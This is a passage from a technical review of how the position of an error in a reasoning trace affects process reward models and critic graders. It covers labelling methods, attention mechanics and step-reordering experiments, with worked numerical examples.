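The reference labels in the same experiment combined the work of physicists with a separate debate between language models. When the physicists and the models both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. Some flags that seem late may therefore be defensible disagreements about where the reasoning first went wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about every figure for early and late flags.

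For judges that score a whole answer, the effect of an error's position seems to depend on the type of model. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors at different points in responses of different lengths. GPT-4o, which writes out its judgment, did worst on errors in the middle, while a reward model that returns only a number did best on errors near the end. Neither model graded individual steps, so this is only indirect evidence about PRMs and critics.

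### What else changes along a trace

The type of error changes with position. Li and colleagues sort errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur. On average, the first wrong step comes at step 1.5 for transformation (restating the problem), 3.0 for decomposition (breaking it into parts), 5.4 for deduction, and 7.2 for integration (combining earlier conclusions). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores close to 80 on integration errors but below 60 on decomposition errors, so its accuracy would tend to rise along the trace even if position itself had no effect.

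Song and colleagues' data have the same problem, although it can't explain all of their results. Their circular-reasoning errors first appear at step 4.9 on average, and their confident false claims at step 11.4. ReasonEval-7B scores 50.1 on the first type and 66.0 on the second, which fits its improvement on later errors. But Math-Shepherd also improves on later errors, even though it scores slightly lower on the later type (47.7 against 50.3). GPT-4o scores almost 9 points higher on the later type, yet the proprietary models show no such improvement on later errors.

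Early errors can also be harder to see. Suppose a solution begins by assuming that x is positive, and nothing looks wrong until step 6 derives x = −2. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. It proposes checking whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support what comes next. A causal PRM can't do the second check when it scores the assumption, because it hasn't seen the later steps. A critic with the whole trace can, but it may mark step 6 as the error. Either grader could therefore place the error too late even if it has no bias toward late positions.

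Results from *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests graders on AI agents that use tools, fit this account. It is easier to notice that a trace has gone wrong than to find where. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

Later steps may also be easier to mark wrong because, as Jia and colleagues note, they inherit earlier mistakes. Song and colleagues' items contain 2.1 wrong steps on average, so some late errors follow an earlier one that has already given the grader a clue.

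Trace length is another confounder. An error at step 12 requires a trace of at least 12 steps, so late errors come disproportionately from long traces, which may belong to harder problems. Wang and colleagues varied the depth of an arithmetic task and found that scores fell sharply on harder problems. With Llama-3.3-70B, a method that only checked forwards scored 99.4% on the smallest problems and 46.6% on the largest. Their own method, which uses both checks, fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

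The same kind of error can do more damage in one step than in another. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that numerical errors planted in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions lowered final accuracy by 14.64% at step 2 and by 51.69% at the last of four steps. A model has less opportunity to recover from a late mistake. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels, so any lower scores it gives to late errors may partly be accurate forecasts of a lower chance of reaching the right answer.

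### Hits and false alarms

Even if early and late errors were equally difficult, accuracy on wrong steps would be an incomplete measure, because it counts the wrong steps that a grader flags (hits) but not the correct steps that it flags (false alarms). A grader could have a higher hit rate late in the trace because it tells right from wrong better there, or only because it gives all late steps lower scores.

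Suppose two graders each flag 40% of wrong steps and 10% of correct steps early in a trace. Later on, both flag 60% of wrong steps, but their false alarms differ:

| Part of the trace | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, both graders | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Late, grader A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Late, grader B | 60% | 22% | 1.03 |

The last column is a standard measure from signal-detection theory of how well a judge separates two kinds of item:

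d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Grader A is better at telling right steps from wrong ones late in the trace. Grader B scores every late step, right or wrong, about half a standard deviation lower, so more steps of both kinds fall below its cut-off. A chart of accuracy on wrong steps would look the same for both graders.

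Real graders differ widely in how readily they flag a step. In tests by Li and colleagues, Skywork-PRM-7B caught 93.0% of wrong steps but also flagged 77.3% of correct ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 42.9% and flagged 9.2%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar leniency in a Qwen PRM, which was right on 95.36% of correct steps but only 30.66% of wrong ones. It attributes such leniency partly to training data in which most steps are correct. Verdicts on whole traces vary in the same way. Of the eight models Yeadon and colleagues tested, the one that flagged the most flawed solutions (97.2%) also flagged 92.2% of sound ones. All these figures pool early and late positions. To tell grader A from grader B, researchers would have to report how often each grader flags wrong steps and correct steps at each position.

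The F1 score takes false alarms into account, but it also depends on how common errors are. A grader that flags 60% of wrong steps and 10% of correct steps has an F1 for detecting wrong steps of 0.48 if 10 steps in 100 are wrong and 0.69 if 40 are. If errors are more common in one part of the trace, F1 can differ there even if the grader behaves the same way throughout.

First-error detection has the opposite problem, because it puts late errors at a disadvantage. A PRM finds an error at step k only if it has let all the earlier steps pass. If its hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are the same at every step, and its mistakes are independent, then

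P(names step k) = H × (1 − F)ᵏ⁻¹

With H at 60% and F at 10%, the PRM finds 54% of errors at step 2 but only 23% at step 10. Its accuracy falls with position even though it treats every step the same way.

The same reasoning can explain why Math-Shepherd reports errors too early, even if it is no more likely to flag early correct steps than later ones. Li and colleagues found that it flagged 26.7% of correct steps. At that rate, it has a 71% chance of flagging at least one of the four correct steps before an error at step 5.

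Constant rates explain the late reports from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B less well. In a nine-step trace where steps 5, 6 and 7 are wrong, its overall rates would put the first flag too early 32% of the time and too late 28% of the time. Something else must make its reports late, perhaps its weakness on decomposition errors, which tend to come early, or a real effect of position.

### The same error in different places

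An experiment by Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, comes closest to separating position from content. They inserted four statements that had nothing to do with the question, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at either the start or the end of a reasoning trace. In one version the statements were true and in another they were false. Language models then judged whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the share of answers that three of the judges accepted:

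| Judge | No insertion | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |

The insertions did more harm at the start of the trace. No step depends on them, so moving them leaves the logic unchanged. This is therefore an order effect, though in the judgment of a whole answer rather than a single step. Tu and colleagues compare it to the way people distrust a whole argument after an early mistake, which is close to Asch's account of first impressions.

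But most of the effect was already there when the statements were true. Testing whether judges notice falsehoods better in one place requires comparing false statements with true ones in the same place. For Qwen3-8B, making the statements false lowered acceptance by a further 13.4 points at the start and 9.8 at the end. For Qwen3-14B, the further drop was 4.8 points at the start and 13.8 at the end. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when the statements at the start were false. Position clearly changed how much an irrelevant interruption lowered acceptance, but it had no consistent effect on how judges responded to false statements.

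Some researchers keep the position of errors nearly constant. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) plants all its numerical errors between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, so that a judge can't find them by inspecting only the first or last step. Each judge also sees the original and altered versions of the same solution. This is a good way to test whether judges check the reasoning at all, but it can't show whether they check some parts more carefully than others.

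An experimenter could isolate the effect of position by keeping the paired versions and moving the error. Suppose a trace has eight steps that each use only numbers from the question, and a ninth that adds up their results. One of the eight contains the error 2 × 3 = 5. The experimenter puts this step first, fourth or eighth and keeps the other seven in the same order. The ninth step always adds up the same values, so the error's wording, premises and consequences stay the same, as does the length of the trace. A matching set of traces with 2 × 3 = 6 in the same places gives the false-alarm rate. If d′ changes with the place of the step, position affects how well the grader distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones. If hits and false alarms rise together in some places while d′ stays the same, the grader is only more inclined to mark steps wrong there.

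## Why step graders learn to use position: training labels and attention

A grader can learn order effects from its training labels. If "wrong" labels are more common at some positions in a trace than at others, a model that takes position into account will fit those labels better. Order effects can also come from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, because attention tends to give some positions more weight than others. Researchers have tested parts of the label explanation on PRMs, but they have tested the attention explanation on other tasks, such as answering questions from a set of documents.

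### Human labels

The human labels in PRM800K, the dataset from Lightman and colleagues' 2023 work, stop at the first mistake, whereas Uesato and colleagues' labels count every later step as wrong too. This choice affects how well position alone predicts the label. Suppose that any step with only correct steps before it has a 10% chance of being wrong. The share of labelled steps marked wrong is then:

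| Labelling rule | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step from the first error onward is wrong | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Labels stop at the first error | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When training labels mark every step after the first error as wrong, a model that can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones does best by lowering its score at each step. The falling score is a sensible estimate of the chance that the whole trace so far is correct. It becomes an order effect if someone reads it as a judgment of the latest step alone.

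Stopping at the first error removes this trend but can leave a weaker one in the opposite direction, because only traces without an earlier mistake have labels at late steps. Suppose half the traces answer easy questions, with a 5% chance of error per step, and half answer hard ones, with a 25% chance. At step 1, 15% of labels are "wrong". By step 8, most of the hard traces have dropped out and the share is 8%, although no trace has become more reliable. Unless a PRM can judge difficulty from the question, it will predict these labels better if it scores later steps higher. Real data may look different because long traces often belong to harder problems, which raises the share of "wrong" labels at late steps.

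Stopping early also means that the PRM never trains on a step that follows a mistake. Zhang and colleagues, who build PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen models, cut their training traces at the first wrong step to avoid confusing the model. Any score such a PRM gives after an error is therefore an extrapolation. First-error detection doesn't use those scores, but the mean and last-step rules do.

### Monte Carlo labels

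Monte Carlo labelling uses sampled completions instead of human annotators to label each step. Zhang and colleagues took about 500,000 maths questions with known answers and generated six to eight solutions to each. A Qwen model then wrote eight independent completions from each step. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one of the eight reaches the right answer, while a soft label is the share that do.

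A wrong step can get a "correct" hard label because a completion may notice the mistake or work around it. If each completion from that step has a chance p of recovering, then

P(wrong step labelled correct) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one completion recovers | Chance that the wrong step is labelled correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

The formula has no term for position, but the labels still depend on position if errors in one part of a trace are easier to recover from. If early errors had a 20% recovery rate and late ones 2%, a PRM trained on the labels would learn to accept most early errors and reject most late ones.

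Zhang and colleagues found that cut-offs stricter than the lenient one-in-eight rule made their PRMs worse. One likely reason is that stricter cut-offs label more correct steps "wrong". Even under the one-in-eight rule, a correct step gets a "wrong" label if all eight completions fail, which is more likely when many steps remain. Suppose the completing model gets each remaining step right 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. With eight steps to go, a completion succeeds 17% of the time, and all eight fail 23% of the time. With one step to go, the chance that all eight fail is close to zero. Soft labels depend on position even more directly, since a correct step gets about 0.17 with eight steps to go and 0.8 with one.

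The false alarms of the resulting PRMs are consistent with this. A PRM trained on 860,000 of these Monte Carlo-labelled solutions flagged errors in 9% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems and 59% of error-free solutions to olympiad problems. For a PRM trained on an AI judge's labels of the same solutions, the rates were 1% and 3%. But a PRM trained on the older Math-Shepherd data, also labelled by Monte Carlo, flagged errors in only 6% of error-free olympiad solutions, so Monte Carlo labelling alone doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues don't break the false alarms down by position, so it is unknown whether they fall mainly on early steps.

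### Recovery from early and late errors

Two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether models recover more easily from early errors. In both, the model continued from an error planted in one step of a correct solution.

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* attributes the greater damage from late errors to "semantic commitment". On this view, an early inconsistency prompts the model to reconsider, but as the solution proceeds, the model commits to its approach and stops checking. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found instead that early errors led to a wrong final answer more often than late ones. They classified 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT on grade-school maths, multiple-choice knowledge questions and hard reasoning puzzles.

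| Place of the error | *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*: fall in accuracy | Jia and Mu: continuations that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | not tested | 33.5% |
| Halfway | 14.6 points | 27.4% |
| Three quarters | 29.6 points | 22.5% |
| Last step | 51.7 points | not tested |

(The left-hand results are for numerical errors in four-step solutions by Qwen2.5-7B.)

Part of the disagreement comes from the last step, which only one of the experiments tested. The last step usually contains the answer, so a model that continues from it can mostly just repeat that answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much the answer line matters by giving models complete solutions to grade-school problems, corrupting a third of each solution at a time and asking for the answer. When the solution ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting the last third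 lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed that line but kept the reasoning, accuracy fell by only 4 points. In solutions written so that the answer did not appear at the end, the first third mattered most. The answer line had almost no effect on a model with 32 billion parameters, but its effect was strong at 3 to 7 billion, and the model in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* has 7 billion.

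The trends also differ between the halfway and three-quarter points, which this doesn't explain. The choice of tasks may account for some of that difference. Jia and Mu found that 3.9% of planted errors led to a wrong answer on grade-school maths, compared with 40.9% on the hard puzzles, so their overall trend comes mostly from tasks other than maths. Many of the planted errors were also verbal, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. In a statistical model of their results, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%.

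Jia and Mu also warn that their trend is partly mechanical, because an early error has more remaining steps to affect. Errors led to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. Among traces with three or four steps remaining, the rates for early, middle and late errors were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady trend. The evidence for the opposite view is also shaky. An appendix to *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* reports falls of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4. These falls are nearly the same at each step and much larger than those in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

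Even reliable average recovery rates would not be enough to work out how many wrong steps Monte Carlo labeling marks as correct. In the main results of *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, 81% of solutions still ended correctly after an error at step 2, and 44% after one at step 4. If every error at a given step had the average chance of recovery, the one-in-eight rule would label at least 99% of the wrong steps as correct in both positions. If some errors were always recoverable and the rest never, it would label 81% as correct at step 2 and 44% at step 4. The difference between early and late labels could therefore be anywhere from negligible to very large.

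Both experiments also started from problems that the model had already solved. Monte Carlo labelling is applied to mistakes that models make themselves, often on problems they can't solve reliably, and models may recover from those much less often. The case for a link with position is strongest at the end of a trace. When the last step states an answer, its label mostly reflects whether that answer is correct, whereas the label of an earlier step depends heavily on how good the completing model is.

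### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge labels steps by reading them, so its labels don't depend on whether a completion would recover from a mistake, but they still reflect the judge's own order effects. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, for example, the critic o3-mini tended to report errors at later steps than the ones where they occurred. A PRM trained on such labels learns to treat the step containing the original mistake as correct.

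PRMs seem to pick up their judge's tendencies. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as their judge. When they tested it as a critic on *ProcessBench*, it accepted 91–97% of sound solutions but located the first error in only 37–63% of flawed ones, depending on the problem set. The PRM trained on its labels accepted 95–99% of sound solutions and located the first error in 22–44% of flawed ones. Both are lenient, but no one has checked whether they miss errors in the same places.

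The same experiments compared all three kinds of label on PRMs built from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Source of labels | Training examples | First-error detection (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, even though there were far fewer of them. The ranking reversed when the PRM picked the best of eight solutions, but the differences were small, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) did better than all three PRMs. Best-of-8 selection checks only the final answer, so it suits a model that predicts well whether a solution will end correctly, even if the model can't tell which step is wrong.

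Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agree on where the error is. The filter kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this data located errors much better than one trained on Monte Carlo labels alone, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. In a larger run that filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones, probably because soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1.

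Filtering removes many bad labels, but it could introduce its own positional bias. Suppose the judge correctly flags an error from which 20% of completions recover. The Monte Carlo label agrees only 17% of the time, so the filter discards most solutions with that kind of error. If only 2% of completions recover, the filter keeps 85% of the solutions. If recoverable errors are concentrated in the early steps, the filtered data will contain few examples of early errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on data filtered this way, reports errors late and has trouble with mistakes in breaking a problem into parts, which tend to come early. This is consistent with a bias from filtering, but it could have other causes, and Zhang and colleagues don't report where the errors in the discarded solutions were.

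### Low scores on the final step

The clearest positional pattern in PRM scores appears at the end of the trace. Four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM) gave their lowest score there in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

This looks like recency, and under the minimum or product rule it means that the last step largely decides the trace's score. But a grader that predicts outcomes would produce the same pattern without favouring the last place as such. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, writes such a prediction as

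vₖ = E[final reward | question, s₁, …, sₖ]

This is the average reward over all the ways the response might continue after step k. Nikulkov notes that it measures the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. Suppose the model that writes the solutions gets a certain problem right 60% of the time. Early in a solution, a good predictor will stay near 0.6 because the outcome is still uncertain. Once the answer appears, the prediction moves close to 1 or 0, so the last score will usually be the highest if the answer is right and often the lowest if it is wrong.

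The share of responses in which an outcome predictor scores the last step lowest could therefore be as high as about the share with wrong answers. In this experiment, a majority vote over eight solutions was wrong about a third of the time, and single solutions were probably wrong at least that often, so outcome prediction could account for much of the 40%.

The training of these PRMs also suggests that they predict outcomes. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the EurusPRM models learned to score steps by training on whether whole responses were right. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the same Qwen model once on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and once on human labels, then tested both versions on solutions that reach the correct answer through a faulty step. Averaged over four problem sets, the version trained on Monte Carlo labels located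 the faulty step in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the version trained on human labels. A model that mainly predicts whether the answer will be right would tend to miss these faulty steps, because the solutions end in correct answers.

Outcome prediction also explains why the last score works best for choosing between solutions when a PRM has been trained on Monte Carlo labels. Suppose one solution opens with an unusual idea and scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while another scores 0.8 at all three steps. If the scores are forecasts, the first solution is more likely to be right, at 0.9 against 0.8. But multiplying the scores gives 0.32 for the first and 0.51 for the second, because the product still includes an early doubt that later steps have resolved. Taking the minimum also ranks the second solution higher, at 0.8 against 0.5, for the same reason. If the scores instead judge each step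 separately, a low score in the middle marks a lasting flaw, and the minimum and product correctly include it.

Nikulkov trained reward models to make this kind of forecast after every token (a word or part of a word). When one of them scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the mistake and then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment formula predicts the same kind of rebound in people. The rebound may be appropriate in a forecast of how much people will like the whole response, since a list with one mistake is better than a list with several, but it would be a fault in a grader of proofs.

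Adding a harmless sentence after the answer, such as a remark that the solution is complete, could separate recency from outcome prediction. If the PRM tends to give its lowest score to whichever step comes last, that score should move to the new sentence. If it predicts outcomes, the score should first drop at the answer and then stay low. Another test would be to remove the answer line, as Garcia did. Garcia suspects that PRMs reward the statement of an answer more than the reasoning behind it, but tested only models that produce answers, not PRMs.

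### How attention favours some places

Labels give a model a reason to use position, but the model also needs some way to detect it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most operations treat a piece of text the same way wherever it stands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to two features of the attention computation, which is

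H = [softmax(QKᵀ / √d) ⊙ M] V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, which are arrays of numbers computed from each token, and d is the length of each query and key. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first. Attention depends on position through the mask M, which blocks attention to later text, and the position encoding, which adjusts Q and K according to each token's position.

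The causal mask generally favours distant content, because information flows only forwards and early text can influence the representation of everything after it. But the most common position encoding, rotary position embedding, tends to weaken attention as distance grows, which favours nearby content. Wang and colleagues illustrated this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They compared its normal performance with its performance when the documents could not attend to one another. The mask generally helped more when the right document came early, and the encoding generally helped more when it came late.

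These forces should affect PRMs and critics differently. A discriminative PRM scores each step as it ends, so the step it is judging is always the nearest text, whether it is step 2 or step 40. The encoding therefore gives no obvious reason to expect different treatment of late steps. But the distance to a step's premises does vary. In the short trace from the start of this report, a + b = 10 follows directly after b = 4, and a = 6 is one step further back. Swapping the two premises hardly matters there, but it might if 30 other steps stood between them. A PRM may therefore have more trouble with steps that rely on distant results than with late steps in general. A critic reads the whole trace before writing its verdict, so the last steps are nearest to the verdict and the first steps have had the most influence on everything after them. The analysis doesn't settle which of these effects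 is stronger. These are predictions from the architecture, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on either kind of step grader.

Wang and colleagues developed PINE, a method that removes the effect of document order without retraining. It lets the documents attend to one another in both directions while keeping the order of words within each one. It then replaces the documents' original positions with new ones based on importance, which it calculates from attention without position encoding. The most important document goes nearest to the token whose attention is being computed. Wang and colleagues prove that the output no longer depends on the order of the input documents.

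In the test closest to step grading, models chose the better of two pieces of reasoning. PINE improved their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, enough for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But each piece was a complete answer, and either could come first. PINE assumes that segments can appear in any order, which is false for steps that use the results of earlier steps.

### Position bias in current models

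The best-known position effect in language models is "lost in the middle", reported in 2023. Models that had to find one relevant document among many did best when it was near the beginning or the end. The curve of accuracy against position resembles Murdock's serial-position curve for human memory.

The effect is much smaller in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and moved the relevant one between five places. They also gave models multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at each of the four options in turn. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst places for questions in English:

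| Model | Multiple choice, answering directly | Multiple choice, reasoning first | Finding a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The document test had only 500 questions per language, so gaps of two or three points could be largely chance. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in some other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. They describe models with a built-in thinking mode, which write long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias.

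Most of the tested PRMs have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which puts them closer to the top of the table than to the bottom, and the discriminative ones don't reason before scoring. Long traces may add to the problem, since Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that position bias persists in tasks with long inputs and gets worse with longer inputs and smaller models. But PRM training changes how a model uses its input, so results for the original model may not apply to the PRM.

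### Longer reasoning and position

Critics usually reason before they give a verdict, but whether this protects them from position bias is less clear than the results of Li and colleagues suggest. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and reasoning method on multiple-choice questions. It found that a given model showed more position bias on questions where it reasoned longer. A model's average bias can hide this pattern. NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias* reports that the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning.

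Harder questions could explain the correlation, because they lead to both longer reasoning and more guessing. The experimenters also cut reasoning off at various points and had the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of continuations that switched to the option in the model's preferred position rose from 16% at early cut-off points to 32% at late ones. This suggests that the bias builds up as the model reasons, although switching answers may also be easier at some points than at others.

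The two sets of results are compatible if knowing the answer usually overrides a preference for a position. Strong models answer most benchmark questions correctly wherever the right option is, so the preference affects few of their answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on choices that reveal attitudes to risk and have no correct answer. When the models reasoned before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in three of them, including Llama 3.1, where it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen 3, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

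Judges of whole answers show a similar difference between questions of fact and questions of preference. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to favour the last answer, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. It suggests that these models have learned from text in which long reasoning leads up to a final answer, and so treat whatever comes last as the more considered conclusion. The format of the training data would then explain the recency bias, without forgetting or a bias built into attention.

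A step that a critic can't verify is like a question without a known answer. If the same mechanism applies, position should have little effect on how the critic grades plain arithmetic slips and more on how it grades doubtful steps in hard proofs, where it also reasons longest. This is still a guess, because the experiments on reasoning length all used a choice between options. Researchers could test it by having a critic check the same trace many times, cutting off its reasoning at different lengths, and recording whether its wrong flags move towards the start or the end of the trace.

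## What happens when independent steps are reordered

*EST-PRM* is the most direct test of order effects in step graders. Shihab and colleagues rearranged the steps of complete solutions while trying to keep every step after its premises. Four of the five PRMs became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the worst-affected lost 40% of its correlation with correctness. It is hard to say how much of the change in scores is a fault, because even a perfect grader would change some of its scores in this test.

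### How the test works

Shihab and colleagues call a PRM position-invariant if

S(q, s_π(1), …, s_π(k)) = S(q, s₁, …, sₖ)

for every allowed reordering π, where q is the question and S is the score of the whole trace. For all five PRMs, S was the mean of the step scores. A PRM can therefore pass even if its step scores change, as long as the changes cancel out.

Shihab and colleagues build the dependency graph by tracking variables, so a step that defines x can't move behind a step that uses x. This works for short arithmetic but can miss dependencies that aren't marked by a variable, as when a step begins "in the other case". Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Strings to Partial Orders*, use a stricter test. They run two operations in both orders through checking software, such as the proof checker Lean, and treat them as interchangeable only if both runs pass and end in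 the same state. That rules out hidden dependencies, but it only works on steps a computer can execute, and most written solutions don't have them.

*EST-PRM* uses three reordering strategies. One reverses the steps as far as the graph allows. The other two shift the movable step with the highest PRM score, one towards the front and the other towards the back.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the traces by writing five solutions to each of 1,000 problems: 400 competition problems, 400 grade-school problems and 200 from Song and colleagues' benchmark. In half of the solutions, the same model inserted a plausible error near the middle and made the later steps follow from it, so that the final answer was wrong. After filtering, 4,687 of the 5,000 traces remained. A trace counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer.

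The first measure is the loss of correlation between score and correctness after reordering. The second is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10%. Because this threshold is relative, a trace that scores 0.30 needs to gain just over 0.03, while one that scores 0.92 can't qualify on a scale that ends at 1. Wrong traces tend to score lower, so they count as inflated more easily.

### Results for five PRMs and a critic

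| Grader | Correlation before | Correlation after | Loss | Scores up by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.152 | 32.8% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.115 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.346 | 0.049 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.399 | 0.035 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.326 | 0.014 | not reported |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | 0.114 | −0.014 | 1.4% |

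When steps were reordered, more than a fifth of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores rose by over 10%, but its correlation hardly fell. This can happen if the scores for right and wrong traces rise together, which preserves the gap between them.

RLHFlow's apparent stability means little because its scores were almost unrelated to correctness. Song and colleagues had already singled out an RLHFlow model of the same size as poor at telling right steps from wrong ones.

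The critic looks far more stable than most of the PRMs, but part of the difference may come from how the experiment scored the two kinds of grader. The critic read the whole trace and returned a single score of 1 or 0, so a reordering that lowered its confidence without reversing its verdict would not change the score. It also had every step in its input in either order, whereas a PRM's mean includes scores it gave partway through, when reordering had changed which steps it had seen.

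### Testing the noise explanation

Shihab and colleagues explain the loss of correlation as random noise. Let S be the original score, Y correctness (1 or 0) and η the change caused by reordering, so that the new score is S′ = S + η. If η is unrelated to correctness, the covariance between score and correctness stays the same. If η is also unrelated to S, the variances add up. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

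ρ′ = ρ × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where ρ and ρ′ are the correlations before and after, and σ_S² and σ_η² are the variances of the original score and of the noise. Solving for the noise gives

σ_η² / σ_S² = (ρ / ρ′)² − 1

For Math-Shepherd, this ratio is (0.381 / 0.229)² − 1, or about 1.77. Reordering would have to add noise with 1.77 times the variance of the original scores, so most of the variation in the new scores would be noise. The ratio is 0.92 for Skywork, 0.30 for DeepSeek and 0.18 for Qwen.

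Noise on this scale is possible for Math-Shepherd, but only if the standard deviation of its original scores was at most 0.30. The noise would have to increase that standard deviation by a factor of 1.66, and scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Shihab and colleagues don't report the variances needed to test this explanation directly.

For RLHFlow the formula gives −0.23, but a variance can't be negative. Noise of this kind can only weaken a positive correlation, so it can't explain a rise. But the rise may be due to chance. With 4,687 independent traces, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.100 is about ±0.028 by the standard formula, more than twice the ±0.011 that the paper reports.

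The paper's account of Math-Shepherd's scores has a more serious problem. After reordering, the scores of corrupted traces drifted upwards while those of correct traces stayed roughly the same. Shihab and colleagues say their formula predicts this pattern, but the pattern contradicts the formula's assumption that changes in score are unrelated to correctness.

Such a drift could lower the correlation without any random noise. Math-Shepherd's average score rose by 0.021, so if half the traces were wrong and only their scores changed, they gained about 0.042 each. That would account for the correlation's entire fall from 0.381 to 0.229 if the original scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. If they were more spread out, the drift would account for less of the fall, and noise would have to account for the rest.

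Averaging a trace's scores over several allowed step orders would reduce random noise, but it would not remove an advantage that wrong traces gain in most of those orders.

### Changes that a good grader would also show

Position invariance is too strict a standard for some PRMs. The PRM of Jia and colleagues, for example, judges all the steps so far together. A perfect grader of this kind gives each step 1 until the first error and 0 from there on. In an eight-step trace with its error at step 5, the mean score is 0.5. If an independent correct step moves from after the error to before it, the mean rises to 0.625, and the trace counts as inflated. If a correct step moves the other way, the mean falls to 0.375. Correct traces still score 1 after reordering.

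However, this can't easily explain why the scores of wrong traces rose. A perfect grader gives its highest scores only to steps before the error. Moving one of these steps earlier doesn't change the mean score, and moving one to after the error lowers it. The reordering strategies should therefore have lowered the scores of wrong traces more often than they raised them, so the increase still looks like a fault in Math-Shepherd.

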